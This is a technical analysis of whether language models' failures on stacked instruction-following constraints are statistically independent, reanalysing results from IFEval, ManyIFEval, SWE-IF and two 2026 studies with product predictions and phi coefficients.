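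This calculation treats the prediction as exact, but it is also estimated from data. If the tester estimates the individual rates on one half of the prompts and the joint rate on the other, both halves contribute noise. With ten constraints at 90%, the tester then needs about 1,200 prompts in each half. The permutation test computes the joint rate and the product from the same responses. A batch with unusually few failures raises both, so much of the noise cancels, and about 300 prompts are enough if they all set the same ten constraints. Separate halves are still the right choice for testing how well a prediction carries over to new prompts.

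### Pooling unlike models

Take two models whose failures are each perfectly independent, one meeting every constraint 95% of the time and the other 35%. At k = 5 the results are:

| | Rate for each constraint | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 95% | 77% |
| Weaker model | 35% | 0.5% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 39% |
| Product of the pooled rates | | 12% |

Pooling the two models' responses would give a joint rate more than three times the product and a phi of about 0.4 between every pair of constraints. Mixing the models creates this correlation, as mixing easy and hard prompts would, so it is not evidence of how either model fails.

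Vasileva's published averages show how large this effect can be. At k = 8, her 15 models met 41% of individual constraints and all eight in 5.7% of responses. The pooled rate gives a prediction of 0.41⁸, or less than 0.1%. Raising each model's own average to the eighth power and then averaging the results gives 1.5%, nearly all of it from GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. Separating the models therefore raises the prediction about twentyfold. The remaining gap may not be due to correlation either, because these averages still pool constraints of very different difficulty. Over the whole test, the models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time but produced a required acrostic, such as exactly five correct sentence initials, only about half the time.

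### Isolated rates in place of in-company rates

Harada and colleagues measured the error this mistake causes in six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At k = 10, multiplying the success rates for constraints tested alone missed the observed joint rate by 34 percentage points on average, while multiplying the rates measured with the other constraints present missed it by 2. The predictions from constraints tested alone were far too optimistic, but they ranked the easier and harder cases fairly well and still had a correlation of 0.90 with the observed rates. A high correlation between predicted and observed rates is therefore not enough to validate the product rule.

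The mistake also makes the analysis of pairs ambiguous. Anand and Chattaraj defined the interaction between two constraints as their joint rate minus the product of their isolated rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −1, the lowest possible value, on the pair of valid JSON and a title of at most ten words. It met each constraint every time when tested separately but never met both together. Interference alone could explain this score. If the model always produced valid JSON and always broke the title limit, the rates measured with both constraints in the prompt would be 100% and 0%. Their product would be zero, the same as the joint rate, so the failures would show no correlation.

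### Impossible combinations

No response can satisfy a prompt that asks for at most 50 words and at least 150. If a model obeys each limit half of the time, the product rule predicts that it will obey both 25% of the time, but the actual joint rate is zero. The correlation between the two outcomes (phi) is then −1 because the prompt contradicts itself.

Large sets of randomly chosen constraints usually include two that cannot both be satisfied. Anand and Chattaraj drew from 22 constraints without screening them for conflicts, reasoning that real prompts are not screened either. They list 15 of the 231 possible pairs as logically impossible, nine of them involving JSON. That is only 6% of pairs, but counting the combinations shows that 39% of random sets of five contain at least one, as do 70% of sets of eight and 93% of sets of twelve. Every set of 19 or more contains an impossible pair,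 so the joint success rate must be zero for any model at 20 constraints, the largest number they tested.

Checking constraints in pairs can miss conflicts among three. *VCIFBench* deliberately includes sets of three constraints in which any two are compatible but all three are not. A success rate of zero also doesn't prove that a constraint is impossible. Xu and colleagues asked for a story of 26 sentences beginning with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve models, all Claude or open-weight, failed in all 369 attempts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 4 of 31. Removing every constraint with a zero success rate would therefore discard genuine failures.

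### Small gaps at low joint rates

When almost no responses meet every constraint, any prediction close to zero will look accurate. At k = 12, Vasileva's models met all the constraints in 1.4% of responses, 1.0 percentage point above her product prediction, and she describes this as approximate independence. But the prediction must have been about 0.4%, so the models succeeded roughly three and a half times as often as predicted.

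A gap in percentage points can also make a small relative error look large. The five-point gap between 90% and 95%, for example, is a relative error of about 5%. Reporting the ratio of observed to predicted success alongside the difference avoids both misreadings, but the ratio needs its own margin of error because, with 200 responses and a joint rate of 1.4%, the comparison would rest on about three successes.

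## Do IFEval-style tests bear out the product prediction?

IFEval-style tests mostly bear out the prediction, provided the success rate for each constraint comes from prompts that set the same number of constraints. In the published results for IFEval and its descendants, the product of these rates is usually within a few percentage points of the rate at which models satisfy all the constraints together. When the rates come from prompts that set only one constraint, the product can be too high by 20 points or more. The small gaps that remain in the first case are not all noise, since almost every model did better than the product on one set of coding problems.

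### IFEval's own scores

IFEval's published scores allow a rough check. Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *M-IFEval*, count 305 IFEval prompts with one constraint, 179 with two and 57 with three, which makes 834 constraints in 541 prompts. If a model meets every constraint with the same chance p, independence predicts

joint success rate = (305p + 179p² + 57p³) ÷ 541

Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in November 2023 and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, in August 2023. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of Chinese models, adds strict scores for three dated versions of GPT-4.

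| Model | Single constraints met | Product prediction | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 S | 55.8% | 43.5% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4 (Zhou and colleagues) | 83.6% | 76.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 83.7% | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | 82.4% | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 version | 85.9% | 79.5% | 81.2% |

Four of the five predictions are within 0.6 points of the result. But this is weak evidence for independence, because IFEval could hardly have produced a large gap. On the 305 prompts with a single constraint, the joint rate and the product are equal by definition. If GPT-4's per-constraint success rate was the same however many constraints a prompt had, its joint rate had to fall between 74.7% and 83.6%, whatever the pattern of failures. A correlation of 0.2 between every pair of constraints would have raised that rate by only 1.6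 points. With ten constraints, each met 90% of the time, the same correlation raises the joint rate from 35% to 57%. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo shows a gap of about 1.6 points, so its failures may well have been correlated enough to matter a great deal in prompts with more constraints.

The formula also assumes one rate for all constraints, and small departures from that assumption can change the result. If GPT-4 met 88.5% of the constraints that were the only one in their prompt and 80.7% of the others, its overall rate would still be 83.6%, but the prediction would rise to 77.0% and the gap would disappear.

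GPT-4 passed three more prompts than predicted, so a few faulty prompts could also create or conceal the difference. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) reports a small number of them in IFEval. One prompt asks for the letter "o" at least six times, but its verifier accepts only responses with fewer than six. Others set constraints that no response can satisfy together.

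IFEval's totals can sometimes reveal a change in how failures cluster. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned in different ways on the same examples. A version trained to predict several tokens at once met 8 more constraints than the ordinary version (0.96 percentage points) and satisfied every constraint on 12 more prompts (2.22 points). The total number of failures fell by less than the number of failed prompts, so the remaining failures must share prompts more often. If failures were independent, the expected gain would have been six or seven prompts. With one run per version, the difference could be chance.

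The new prompts that Dussolle and colleagues wrote in Spanish, Japanese and French are even less informative about clustering, because only 15 of the 115 Spanish prompts, 44 of the 172 Japanese prompts and 89 of the 235 French prompts set more than one constraint.

### Longer lists of constraints

Harada and colleagues built two benchmarks with longer lists of constraints. ManyIFEval contains the 216 writing tasks described earlier, each with one to ten compatible constraints. StyleMBPP takes 500 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark and adds one to six style rules to each. The rules require a licence notice, two-space indentation, a description inside every function, lines of at most 79 characters and variable names of at least three characters, and they forbid certain comparisons with True, False and None. A program checks every rule.

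The researchers ran ten models from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o3-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, two sizes of Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. For six of them, they estimated the rate for each constraint on about half of the data and compared the two product predictions with joint success rates on the other half. The average errors, in percentage points and ignoring their direction, were:

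| Rates multiplied | ManyIFEval, k = 5 | ManyIFEval, k = 10 | StyleMBPP, k = 3 | StyleMBPP, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 21 | 34 | 15 | 31 |
| In-company | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The product of in-company rates predicts the joint rate about as accurately as this test can measure. The test half of ManyIFEval has about 109 prompts at each k, and a joint rate measured on so few prompts typically misses its true value by about three points, so the four-point error at k = 5 is close to what chance alone would produce. The two-point error at k = 10 is weaker evidence, because three of the six models met all ten constraints in 4% of responses or fewer, and any low prediction would have been close for them.

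The size of the error from isolated rates is less certain. The paper lists each model's average rate at k = 1, and raising those averages to the tenth power overshoots the joint rate by 22 points on average, compared with 34 in the main comparison. Each isolated rate in the main comparison rests on about seven responses, because about 107 single-constraint prompts are spread over 15 types, while each in-company rate at k = 10 rests on about 70. Noise in the isolated rates could therefore explain part of the difference between the two methods. Both methods still give large errors, and interference explains most of the error in each. For example, GPT-4o met 94% of constraints at k = 1 and 85% at k = 10. The tenth powers of those rates are 54% and 20%, and the model met all ten constraints in 21% of its responses.

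### Is the remaining gap positive or negative?

The published errors are absolute, so they do not show whether models did better or worse than the product. The averages for each model give some indication. These are the results on ManyIFEval at k = 10 for seven of the models:

| Model | Single constraints met | Tenth power of that rate | Joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 98% | 82% | 78% |
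| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92% | 43% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 43% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 25% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75% | 6% | 2% |

Across all ten models, with o3-mini counted at three settings, the per-constraint success rate raised to the tenth power averages 33%, while the models meet all ten constraints 31% of the time. With five constraints, the corresponding figures are 60% and 59%. The models therefore seem to have done slightly worse than independence predicts, which would suggest that meeting one constraint sometimes causes a model to fail another.

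A simpler explanation is that some constraints are harder than others. If each prompt draws its constraints at random from a fixed list, unequal difficulty makes the product of their pass rates lower, on average, than the mean rate raised to the same power. GPT-4o's pass rates for constraints tested alone range from 62% for a specific character count to 100% for a title. Their average is 90.4%, and 0.904¹⁰ is 36.5%, but the products for random sets of ten average 34.7%. An effect of this size, plus rounding in the published rates, could account for most of the two-point shortfall. The data therefore do not show whether the correlation is positive or negative, but they do limit its size. If every pair of constraints had a correlation of 0.05, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have met all ten in about 55% of its responses instead of 48%.

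StyleMBPP gives a cleaner comparison at k = 6, because every prompt sets the same six rules. When each rule was given alone, GPT-4o's success rates were 100% for three of them, 99.2% for the rule on comparisons, 86.8% for line length and 79.4% for variable names. The product of these rates is 68.4%, and the joint success rate was 68%. GPT-4o's average success rate per rule was 94% whether the rules were given alone or together, so for this model and these rules, the isolated rates were a good substitute for rates measured with all six rules present.

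For the same six rules, the isolated prediction failed for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept to the line limit in only 20% and 2% of programs when the other five rules were present. Gemini met the other five rules 94% of the time on average, so the product of its six rates, measured with all the rules present, can be at most 15%. It met all six in 13% of programs. Using only its overall average of 82% would have given 0.82⁶, or 30%, because the average doesn't show that one rule causes most of the failures. Claude's result is little evidence about correlation, since a model that keeps to the line limit in 2% of programs cannot meet all six rules more often than that.

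Qwen2.5 72B may be a case of positive correlation. At k = 6, it met 69% of individual rules and met all six in 11% of programs. Independent failures would give a joint rate of 11% only if all six rules were about equally hard for the model, which is unlikely given how much their difficulty differed for GPT-4o.

### Does interference come from conflicts between constraints?

The mix of constraints in ManyIFEval may differ between k = 1 and k = 10, which could explain some of the fall in average rates. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) avoided this problem in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*. They attached ten compatible constraints to each of 538 requests from IFEval, then deleted constraints at random to make versions with eight, six, four and two. The mix should therefore stay the same on average, but the rate at which models met individual constraints still fell as k rose.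 Llama 3.3 70B met 88% of constraints at k = 2 and 66% at k = 10, while Mixtral 8x7B's rate fell from 56% to 39%.

Elder and colleagues attribute part of the decline to "soft conflicts", pairs of constraints that are hard but possible to satisfy together, such as writing at least 300 words without repeating any. To measure these conflicts, they prompted a model with each pair from a list and counted the responses that missed at least one constraint. The conflict score is the sum of these counts over all ordered pairs, divided by k. For Llama 3.3 70B, it rose from 0.24 at k = 2 to 2.03 at k = 10.

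That rise comes almost entirely from the formula. Each constraint has one partner at k = 2 and nine at k = 10, so the score would grow ninefold even if the average pair stayed equally difficult. Dividing the score by k − 1 gives 0.24 at k = 2 and 0.23 at k = 10, so the average pair is no harder in longer lists. The score also counts pairs of hard, unrelated constraints as conflicting, because the model will often miss one of them anyway.

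The score provides another check on the product rule. If the score at k = 2 is read as a share of responses, Llama missed at least one constraint in 24% of them and met both in 76%. It met single constraints 87% to 88% of the time, which squares to 76% to 77%. Failures in these pairs were therefore close to independent on average, although positive correlations in some pairs could cancel out negative ones in others.

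### Multiplicative decay in coding tasks

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain their results in *SWE-IF* by saying that each added instruction "multiplicatively" reduces the chance of satisfying all of them, which produces exponential decay. They do not test this explanation, but their tables contain the figures needed to do so.

The researchers compiled 30 coding rules, such as a limit on branches per function or a required documentation style, and wrote a verifier for each. They left out most rules that Gemini 2.5 Flash already followed more than 90% of the time. A language model then chose five relevant, compatible rules for each problem in two existing benchmarks. The resulting tests are Big-SWE-IF, with 1,140 practical programming tasks, and Live-SWE-IF, with 1,055 problems from programming contests. Two of the researchers checked 500 of the chosen rules by hand and found no conflicts.

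Zhong and colleagues evaluated 31 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. In one setting, the prompt listed all the rules at once. In the other, the model first solved the problem and then received the rules one at a time, revising its code after each. For the Live-SWE-IF results, they excluded models with errors on more than 10% of tasks, which left 24.

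The fifth power of a model's average rate is a reasonable product prediction here. Unequal difficulty matters less than in ManyIFEval because each problem uses only five of 30 rules, and would probably lower the prediction by no more than about a point. Averaged over models, the results at k = 5 are:

| Test | Product prediction | Joint success rate | Models above the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
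| Big-SWE-IF, all rules at once | 23.0% | 23.5% | 14 of 31 |
| Big-SWE-IF, one rule at a time | 26.0% | 28.0% | 28 of 31 |
| Live-SWE-IF, all rules at once | 14.9% | 17.0% | 22 of 24 |
| Live-SWE-IF, one rule at a time | 19.7% | 23.6% | 24 of 24 |

On the practical tasks with all rules in one prompt, multiplying the rates for single rules describes the decline very well. Interference is mild, with the average rate for single rules falling from 77% at k = 1 to 73% at k = 5. Predictions from the k = 1 rates average 29.4%, so interference lowers the result by about six points, and correlation raises it by at most a point or two.

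On the contest problems, by contrast, success falls more slowly than multiplication predicts. With all rules in one prompt, the average rate for single rules was 67.1% at both k = 1 and k = 5, so there was no overall interference. The joint rate was about a seventh higher than the product, and a fifth higher when rules arrived one at a time. However, 24 results out of 24 are not 24 independent confirmations, because all the models worked on the same problems, and a few very easy or very hard ones could push many models in the same direction.

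Responses that fail completely are another possible cause. Zhong and colleagues note that models failed to produce complete answers far more often on Live-SWE-IF, because of errors at the service that ran them or a limit of 32,768 tokens. Claude 4 Opus met 79% of single rules in the single-prompt setting, so it would meet all five in 30% of responses if failures were independent, but it did so in 35%. Both the 79% and the 35% would follow if about 4% of its responses had failed every rule and the failures in the rest were independent.

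The largest gap between prediction and result for any single model in the single-prompt tests is on the practical tasks. o3-mini at high reasoning effort was predicted to meet all five rules in 19% of responses, but it met them in 28%. Complete failures in nearly 10% of its responses would explain the difference. They would also fit the 13% drop in the share of problems it solved correctly when the prompt included five rules, the largest drop of all 31 models. But the averages could be the same if some problems made all the rules harder to follow, and only the verdicts for individual responses can separate the two explanations.

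## Do failures stay independent as more constraints are stacked?

Failures often do not stay independent, and they become less independent as the number of constraints (k) grows. Vasileva (2026) concluded that failures are "nearly independent" in prompts with up to twelve constraints, but her own figures show more clustering than that conclusion allows. Anand and Chattaraj (2026) found many conflicts between particular pairs of constraints in prompts with up to twenty, but these are mostly interference or plain contradictions, which are not evidence of correlation.

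### Up to twelve compatible constraints

Vasileva's benchmark, Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), has 36 types of constraint, such as an exact word count, a forbidden letter, sentences in alphabetical order, a markdown table or a set of integers with a given sum. To build a prompt, a program picks a topic, draws k types at random, fills in details such as the word count, and draws again if its compatibility checker finds a contradiction. In one prompt with k = 4, the model must write a short essay about renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has three paragraphs of at least two sentences, uses no word longer than eight characters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

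Fifteen models answered 4,083 such prompts, and rule-based verifiers checked every constraint. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Claude 4.6 Opus, Claude 4.7 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.1. Averaged over all of them, the share of individual constraints met fell by about 8% with each added constraint:

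average rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

Vasileva fitted this curve to the results for prompts with one to eight constraints (k = 1 to 8), and it predicted the results for k = 9 to 12 with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. At k = 8, the models met 40.7% of individual constraints but met all eight in 5.7% of responses.

The curve fits the average of the fifteen models much better than it fits some of the individual models. Claude 4.7 Opus improved from 79% at k = 1 to 85% at k = 3 before falling to 37% at k = 12. GPT-5.5 has a fitted factor of 0.973 per constraint, which would put it at about 73% at k = 12, but it reached only 53%. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the steepest decline, but its factor rose from 0.730 to 0.877 in a follow-up test with a higher output limit. In the same follow-up, Vasileva asked Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan before answering, and the decline was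 almost the same as in a control with an equal output limit and no plan.

Vasileva attributes the collapse in joint success to accumulation rather than interference, by which she means particular pairs of constraints disrupting each other. In the broader sense used so far, her results show a great deal of interference. She found no significant difference in difficulty between the types of constraint in larger and smaller sets, judging by their success rates at k = 1, so the same types became harder to satisfy alongside other constraints. Success rates for constraints on the structure of the text, such as its sentence count, fell from their initial level twice as fast as those for constraints on particular words and letters.

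### What each model's rates predict

Pooled rates cannot show that failures are nearly independent, because they mix strong models with weak ones. Even using each model's own average, the product at k = 8 is only 1.5%, compared with the observed 5.7%.

Vasileva lists each model's average rate at every k. She gives no joint rates by model and k, but she does report the smallest k at which each model's joint rate drops below 50%. For GPT-5.5 this is seven, so it must have met all constraints in at least half of its responses at k = 6. That is enough to test the product for several models:

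| Model | k | Average rate per constraint | Product prediction | Joint success rate | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 85.8% | 40% | at least 50% | at least 0.12 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 5 | 80.2% | 33% | at least 50% | at least 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 71.7% | 37% | at least 50% | at least 0.34 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 3 | 77.1% | 46% | below 50% | none |

The last column gives the smallest correlation that would produce the joint rate in the beta-binomial model. For the first three models, this correlation is well above the average phi of 0.067 that Vasileva reports. The predictions treat all constraints as equally hard. Accounting for unequal difficulty would normally lower the predicted rates for random sets, so the true gaps are probably larger. With a few hundred prompts at each k, chance could move these rates by a few points but is unlikely to explain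 gaps of 10 to 17 points.

The failures of Llama 3.1 405B may be close to independent, or even slightly negatively correlated, while those of GPT-5.5 clearly cluster. Over all values of k, Llama 3.1 405B met every constraint in 12.4% of responses, and GPT-5.5 did so in 64%. The satisfiable prompts contain about five constraints on average, and plausible ways of spreading these prompts over k give product predictions, which assume independent failures, of 14% to 16% for Llama 3.1 405B and 54% to 55% for GPT-5.5. Refusals and answers that the scoring program failed to extract could account for part of the difference between the models, since each can break several constraints at once.

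The rates at k = 1 make it possible to separate interference from correlation. These are the figures for k = 8, averaged over the fifteen models:

| | All eight constraints met |
|---|---|
| Product of each model's average rate at k = 1 | 15% |
| Product of each model's average rate at k = 8 | 1.5% |
| Observed | 5.7% |

Interference cuts the prediction to a tenth, and clustering then raises the result almost fourfold. An analyst who saw only the first and last rows would find the interference but miss the correlation.

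Vasileva also takes the shape of the joint curve as support for independence. The joint success rate is multiplied by a nearly constant 0.69 with each added constraint, and she expects uncorrelated failures to produce this exponential decay. They would if each constraint's success rate stayed fixed. But each added constraint also lowers the success rates of all the others, so if failures were independent within each model, the joint rate would fall by a growing proportion each time. The steady decay therefore fits a mixture of interference, correlation and differences between models better than it fits independence.

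### The surplus that appears to vanish

Vasileva compares the joint rate with a product prediction at every number of constraints, k, and calls the difference "synergy". This difference falls from 26 points at k = 1 to about one point at k = 12, and she concludes that the models converge to independence as constraints accumulate.

The surplus at k = 1 cannot come from correlation and probably arose because she multiplied rates averaged over all values of k. The rest of the series supports this explanation, since raising each model's overall average to the fourth, eighth and twelfth powers gives predictions close to those implied by her reported differences. The last column below instead uses each model's rate at the matching k.

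| k | Joint success rate | Prediction implied by the reported surplus | Prediction from rates at the same k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.7% | 44% | 70.7% |
| 4 | about 22.5% (fitted curve) | about 8.5% | 16% |
| 8 | 5.7% | about 2% | 1.5% |
| 12 | 1.4% | 0.4% | less than 0.01% |

A rate averaged over all k is too low for short lists and too high for long ones, so it creates a false surplus at k = 1 and hides most of the real one at k = 12. When the rate is matched to each k, the joint rate equals the prediction at k = 1 and is about 1.4 times the prediction at k = 4, almost four times at k = 8, and more than a hundred times at k = 12.

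The last factor is very uncertain because only a few responses met all twelve constraints, but the direction is clear. Even the best model, GPT-5.5, would meet all twelve only 0.05% of the time if it met each one independently 53% of the time. If the joint rate of 1.4% is an average over fifteen models, it is far higher than independence would allow, so the successes must come from responses or prompts that were much more favourable than average.

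### What a mean phi of 0.067 can establish

Vasileva's phi coefficients are better evidence than her surplus, because she calculated them separately for each model and at fixed k, for k ≥ 4. She then took the median across models for each pair of constraints. These medians averaged +0.067 over the 601 pairs, and 54% of them were within 0.05 of zero.

Phi is hard to measure for individual pairs of constraint types because two given types rarely appear in the same prompt. Pooling the prompts from k = 4 to k = 12 gives each pair roughly 100 to 150 examples per model, and a phi based on 100 examples has a standard error of about 0.1. Taking the median over fifteen models reduces this noise, but less than it would if the models had answered different prompts. The number of pairs within 0.05 of zero therefore depends heavily on sampling error, while the average over all 601 pairs is much more stable.

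Even a correlation this small matters over eight constraints. A model that meets each constraint 41% of the time would meet all eight 0.08% of the time if its failures were independent. With a correlation of 0.067 between every pair, the beta-binomial model raises that to about 0.5%. The results for Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro also suggest that some models' failures cluster strongly, which the median does not show.

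In an earlier version of the study, which used 30 types of constraint and 14 models, Vasileva reported a mean phi of 0.017, with 87% of pairs within 0.05 of zero. The mean was four times higher in the later version, but both the constraints and the models had changed, so it is impossible to say which change raised it. The difference does show that near independence depends partly on which constraints and models are tested.

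The earlier version also included a visual task. Ten models that accept images had to select objects from generated scenes under up to eight constraints, and their failures were correlated with a phi of 0.89. Vasileva attributes 87.9% of the variance in joint failures to a single perception factor. A model that misreads the scene tends to get every constraint wrong. Suppose a model met each of eight constraints 60% of the time. It would meet all eight in 1.7% of responses if failures were independent, but in about 53% under a beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.89.

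When the individual success rates are held fixed, a positive phi raises the rate at which both constraints are satisfied, while a negative phi indicates a trade-off. Vasileva reads the sign the wrong way round, arguing that choosing constraints carefully cannot help because almost no pair has a negative phi. Choosing overlapping constraints can raise the joint success rate, although users rarely have that freedom.

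Her count of negative pairs is also incomplete. The main text mentions only one pair with a negative phi, but the appendix shows that this count covers only values below −0.05. It lists another negative pair, a forbidden letter and a forbidden word, at −0.039. These values are small, but mild trade-offs may be more common than the main text suggests.

### Up to twenty constraints with contradictions left in

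For their unscreened stacks, Anand and Chattaraj wrote 24 short instructions and used the 22 that a program can verify, including valid JSON, at most 50 words, at least 150 words, exactly five bullets, lowercase only, and a section headed "Assumptions". They drew 30 random stacks at each size (1, 3, 5, 8, 12, 16 and 20 instructions) and paired each stack with 10 requests for advice. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini.

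| Share of instructions met | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

These are averages for single instructions, not joint success rates. The joint rate at 20 instructions must be zero because the set includes 15 pairs of instructions that cannot be followed together. Nine of these pair JSON with a rule about bullets, headings or a fixed line of text. Three pair lowercase with a rule that requires a capital letter, two pair a code block around the whole response with text that must stand outside it, and one pairs the two word limits.

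The contradictions also limit the averages in the table. Eliminating every impossible pair requires removing four of the 22 instructions: JSON, lowercase, the code block and one of the word limits. In a random stack of 20, the largest set without an impossible pair contains about 82% of the instructions on average. Even a perfect model could therefore average no more than about 82%, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's fall to 60% is less severe than it appears.

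The impossible pairs cannot explain the differences between the models, since all three faced the same contradictions. The number of conflicts does not explain them either, because GPT-5-mini had the fewest significant conflicts between satisfiable instructions but the steepest fall. Anand and Chattaraj therefore attribute its decline to accumulation, although they describe the overall decline as driven by conflicts between pairs. The results also depend on the task. When the request was a programming problem, GPT-5-mini met 44% of 20 instructions, nearly the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 45%.

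Rewriting the prompt recovers part of the loss for weaker models. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group the instructions by type, merge those that overlapped and state which took priority in a conflict. With 20 instructions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average rate from 20% to 32%, while adding extra text or only changing the order raised it by about one percentage point. Some of GPT-5-mini's failures therefore depend on how the prompt presents the instructions, though rewriting can't make it possible to follow two instructions that are incompatible.

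### Do the conflicting pairs fail independently?

In Anand and Chattaraj's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6, 26 of the 216 satisfiable pairs (about 12%) fell significantly below the product prediction. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 34 such pairs and GPT-5-mini had 23. For each model, more pairs were significantly above the prediction than below it (42, 48 and 27, respectively).

The estimate of 12% (26 of 216 pairs) lies outside its printed 95% interval of 4.6% to 11.6%, so one of the printed numbers is probably wrong or refers to a different calculation. Treating the pairs as independent observations would give an interval of about 8% to 17%. The prediction before the experiment was that at least 15% of pairs would conflict, and the result reaches that level only if the count includes the 15 impossible pairs.

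A more serious problem is that these predictions use isolated rates, which mix interference with correlation. Take the limit of 50 words and the heading "Reasoning". Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed each instruction every time when it was alone, but followed both in only 40% of responses when they were together. The reported interaction is 40% minus 100%, or −0.60. The same result is consistent with very different patterns:

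| Word limit met in the combined prompt | Heading met in the combined prompt | Both met | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% | +1 |
| 63% | 63% | 40% | 0 |
| 70% | 70% | 40% | −0.43 |

If the two instructions always fail together, phi is at its maximum, even though the interaction score is strongly negative. In a fourth pattern, the model always includes the heading, and phi is undefined because that outcome never varies. Only the success rates in the combined prompt distinguish these cases.

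The pairs that scored above the prediction are equally ambiguous. Anand and Chattaraj found that models often followed an instruction to name at least two sources more reliably when it was paired with another instruction, and suggest that a required section gives models a place to put the citations. If so, requiring the section raises the success rate for naming sources. This is the opposite of interference, but it doesn't necessarily mean that failures on the two instructions are correlated.

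The individual estimates are also imprecise. The published rates for the strongest conflicts are nearly all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 responses per condition. A test of that size can detect a fall from 100% to 40% but will miss most small effects. Rankings of the 231 interactions correlated at 0.23 to 0.28 between models. The paper presents this as evidence of a shared structure, but the calculation includes the impossible pairs, which rank near the bottom for any model that usually follows each instruction on its own. Agreement on satisfiable pairs is therefore probably weaker.

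### The JSON cascade

Anand and Chattaraj illustrate the conflicts with one GPT-5-mini response to eight stacked instructions. The model returned valid JSON, mentioned a year, used the word "therefore" and stayed under 50 words. It failed the other four instructions, which required a final line beginning "Summary:", a title of at most ten words on the first line, a section headed "Assumptions", and lowercase throughout.

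The paper says that JSON made all four failed instructions impossible to follow, but this is true of only two. A JSON object cannot have a separate summary line after it or a markdown heading inside it. The title failed because the model put the whole object on one line of 29 words, and JSON written over several lines would have passed. The lowercase rule failed because the output contained a capital letter, although JSON allows lowercase names and values. The paper's list of impossible pairs includes neither JSON with a title nor JSON with all lowercase. A response could have met six of the eight instructions, and the model met four.

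A choice of format like this creates two kinds of correlation. Suppose that a model returns JSON in half of its responses and ordinary text in the rest. In the JSON responses it breaks four other rules. In the ordinary text it meets each of those four 90% of the time, independently. The results would be:

- The model meets each of the four rules 45% of the time, but phi between any two of them is +0.82, because they all fail when the output is JSON.
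- Phi between the JSON rule and each of the four is −0.90, because the model never meets both.
- The model meets all four text rules in 33% of responses, compared with 4% if they were independent.
- It never meets all five rules, although the product prediction is about 2%.

The joint rate for the four text rules is higher than the product of their individual rates, but the joint rate for all five constraints is zero. The average phi over the ten pairs is +0.13, so a reader who relied on it would wrongly expect the joint rate for all five to be higher than the product too.

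These correlations would not appear if the model returned JSON every time the prompt asked for it. All four rules would then fail in every response, and phi is undefined for an outcome that never varies. The product of the individual pass rates and the joint pass rate would both be zero.

Random stacks can make rules seem correlated across the whole benchmark. Consider stacks of eight that require both the summary line and the section headed "Assumptions". The JSON rule is in 30% of these. If a model always fails both requirements when JSON is required, and otherwise meets each of them 90% of the time independently, the correlation between the two outcomes (phi) is 0.73 over all such stacks. This correlation comes entirely from whether the stack includes the JSON rule, because the failures are independent once the list of instructions is fixed. A study of how failures cluster on a particular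 prompt should therefore compare stacks with the same instructions, or at least account for the instructions that conflict.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Vasileva used a checker to remove most contradictions before testing, and it rejected about 82% of random combinations at k = 8. Anand and Chattaraj kept the contradictions in their prompts, where they affect about 70% of stacks of that size. Vasileva's weak correlations therefore describe prompts without the strongest trade-offs.

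Her screening may not be complete. The published list of incompatible pairs omits at least one pair that she proves impossible elsewhere, which requires every word to be unique and the last word of each sentence to be the first word of the next. The list also blocks a rule requiring the whole response to be JSON, which is not among the final 36 types, so it may belong to an earlier pool. About a quarter of the supposedly satisfiable prompts were not satisfied by any model. Most of these may just be very hard, but the checker is the only evidence that they are possible.

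The baselines also differ. If adding a constraint made every other constraint harder but the resulting failures were independent, Vasileva's phi would stay at zero, while Anand and Chattaraj's comparison with isolated rates would show a conflict in every pair.

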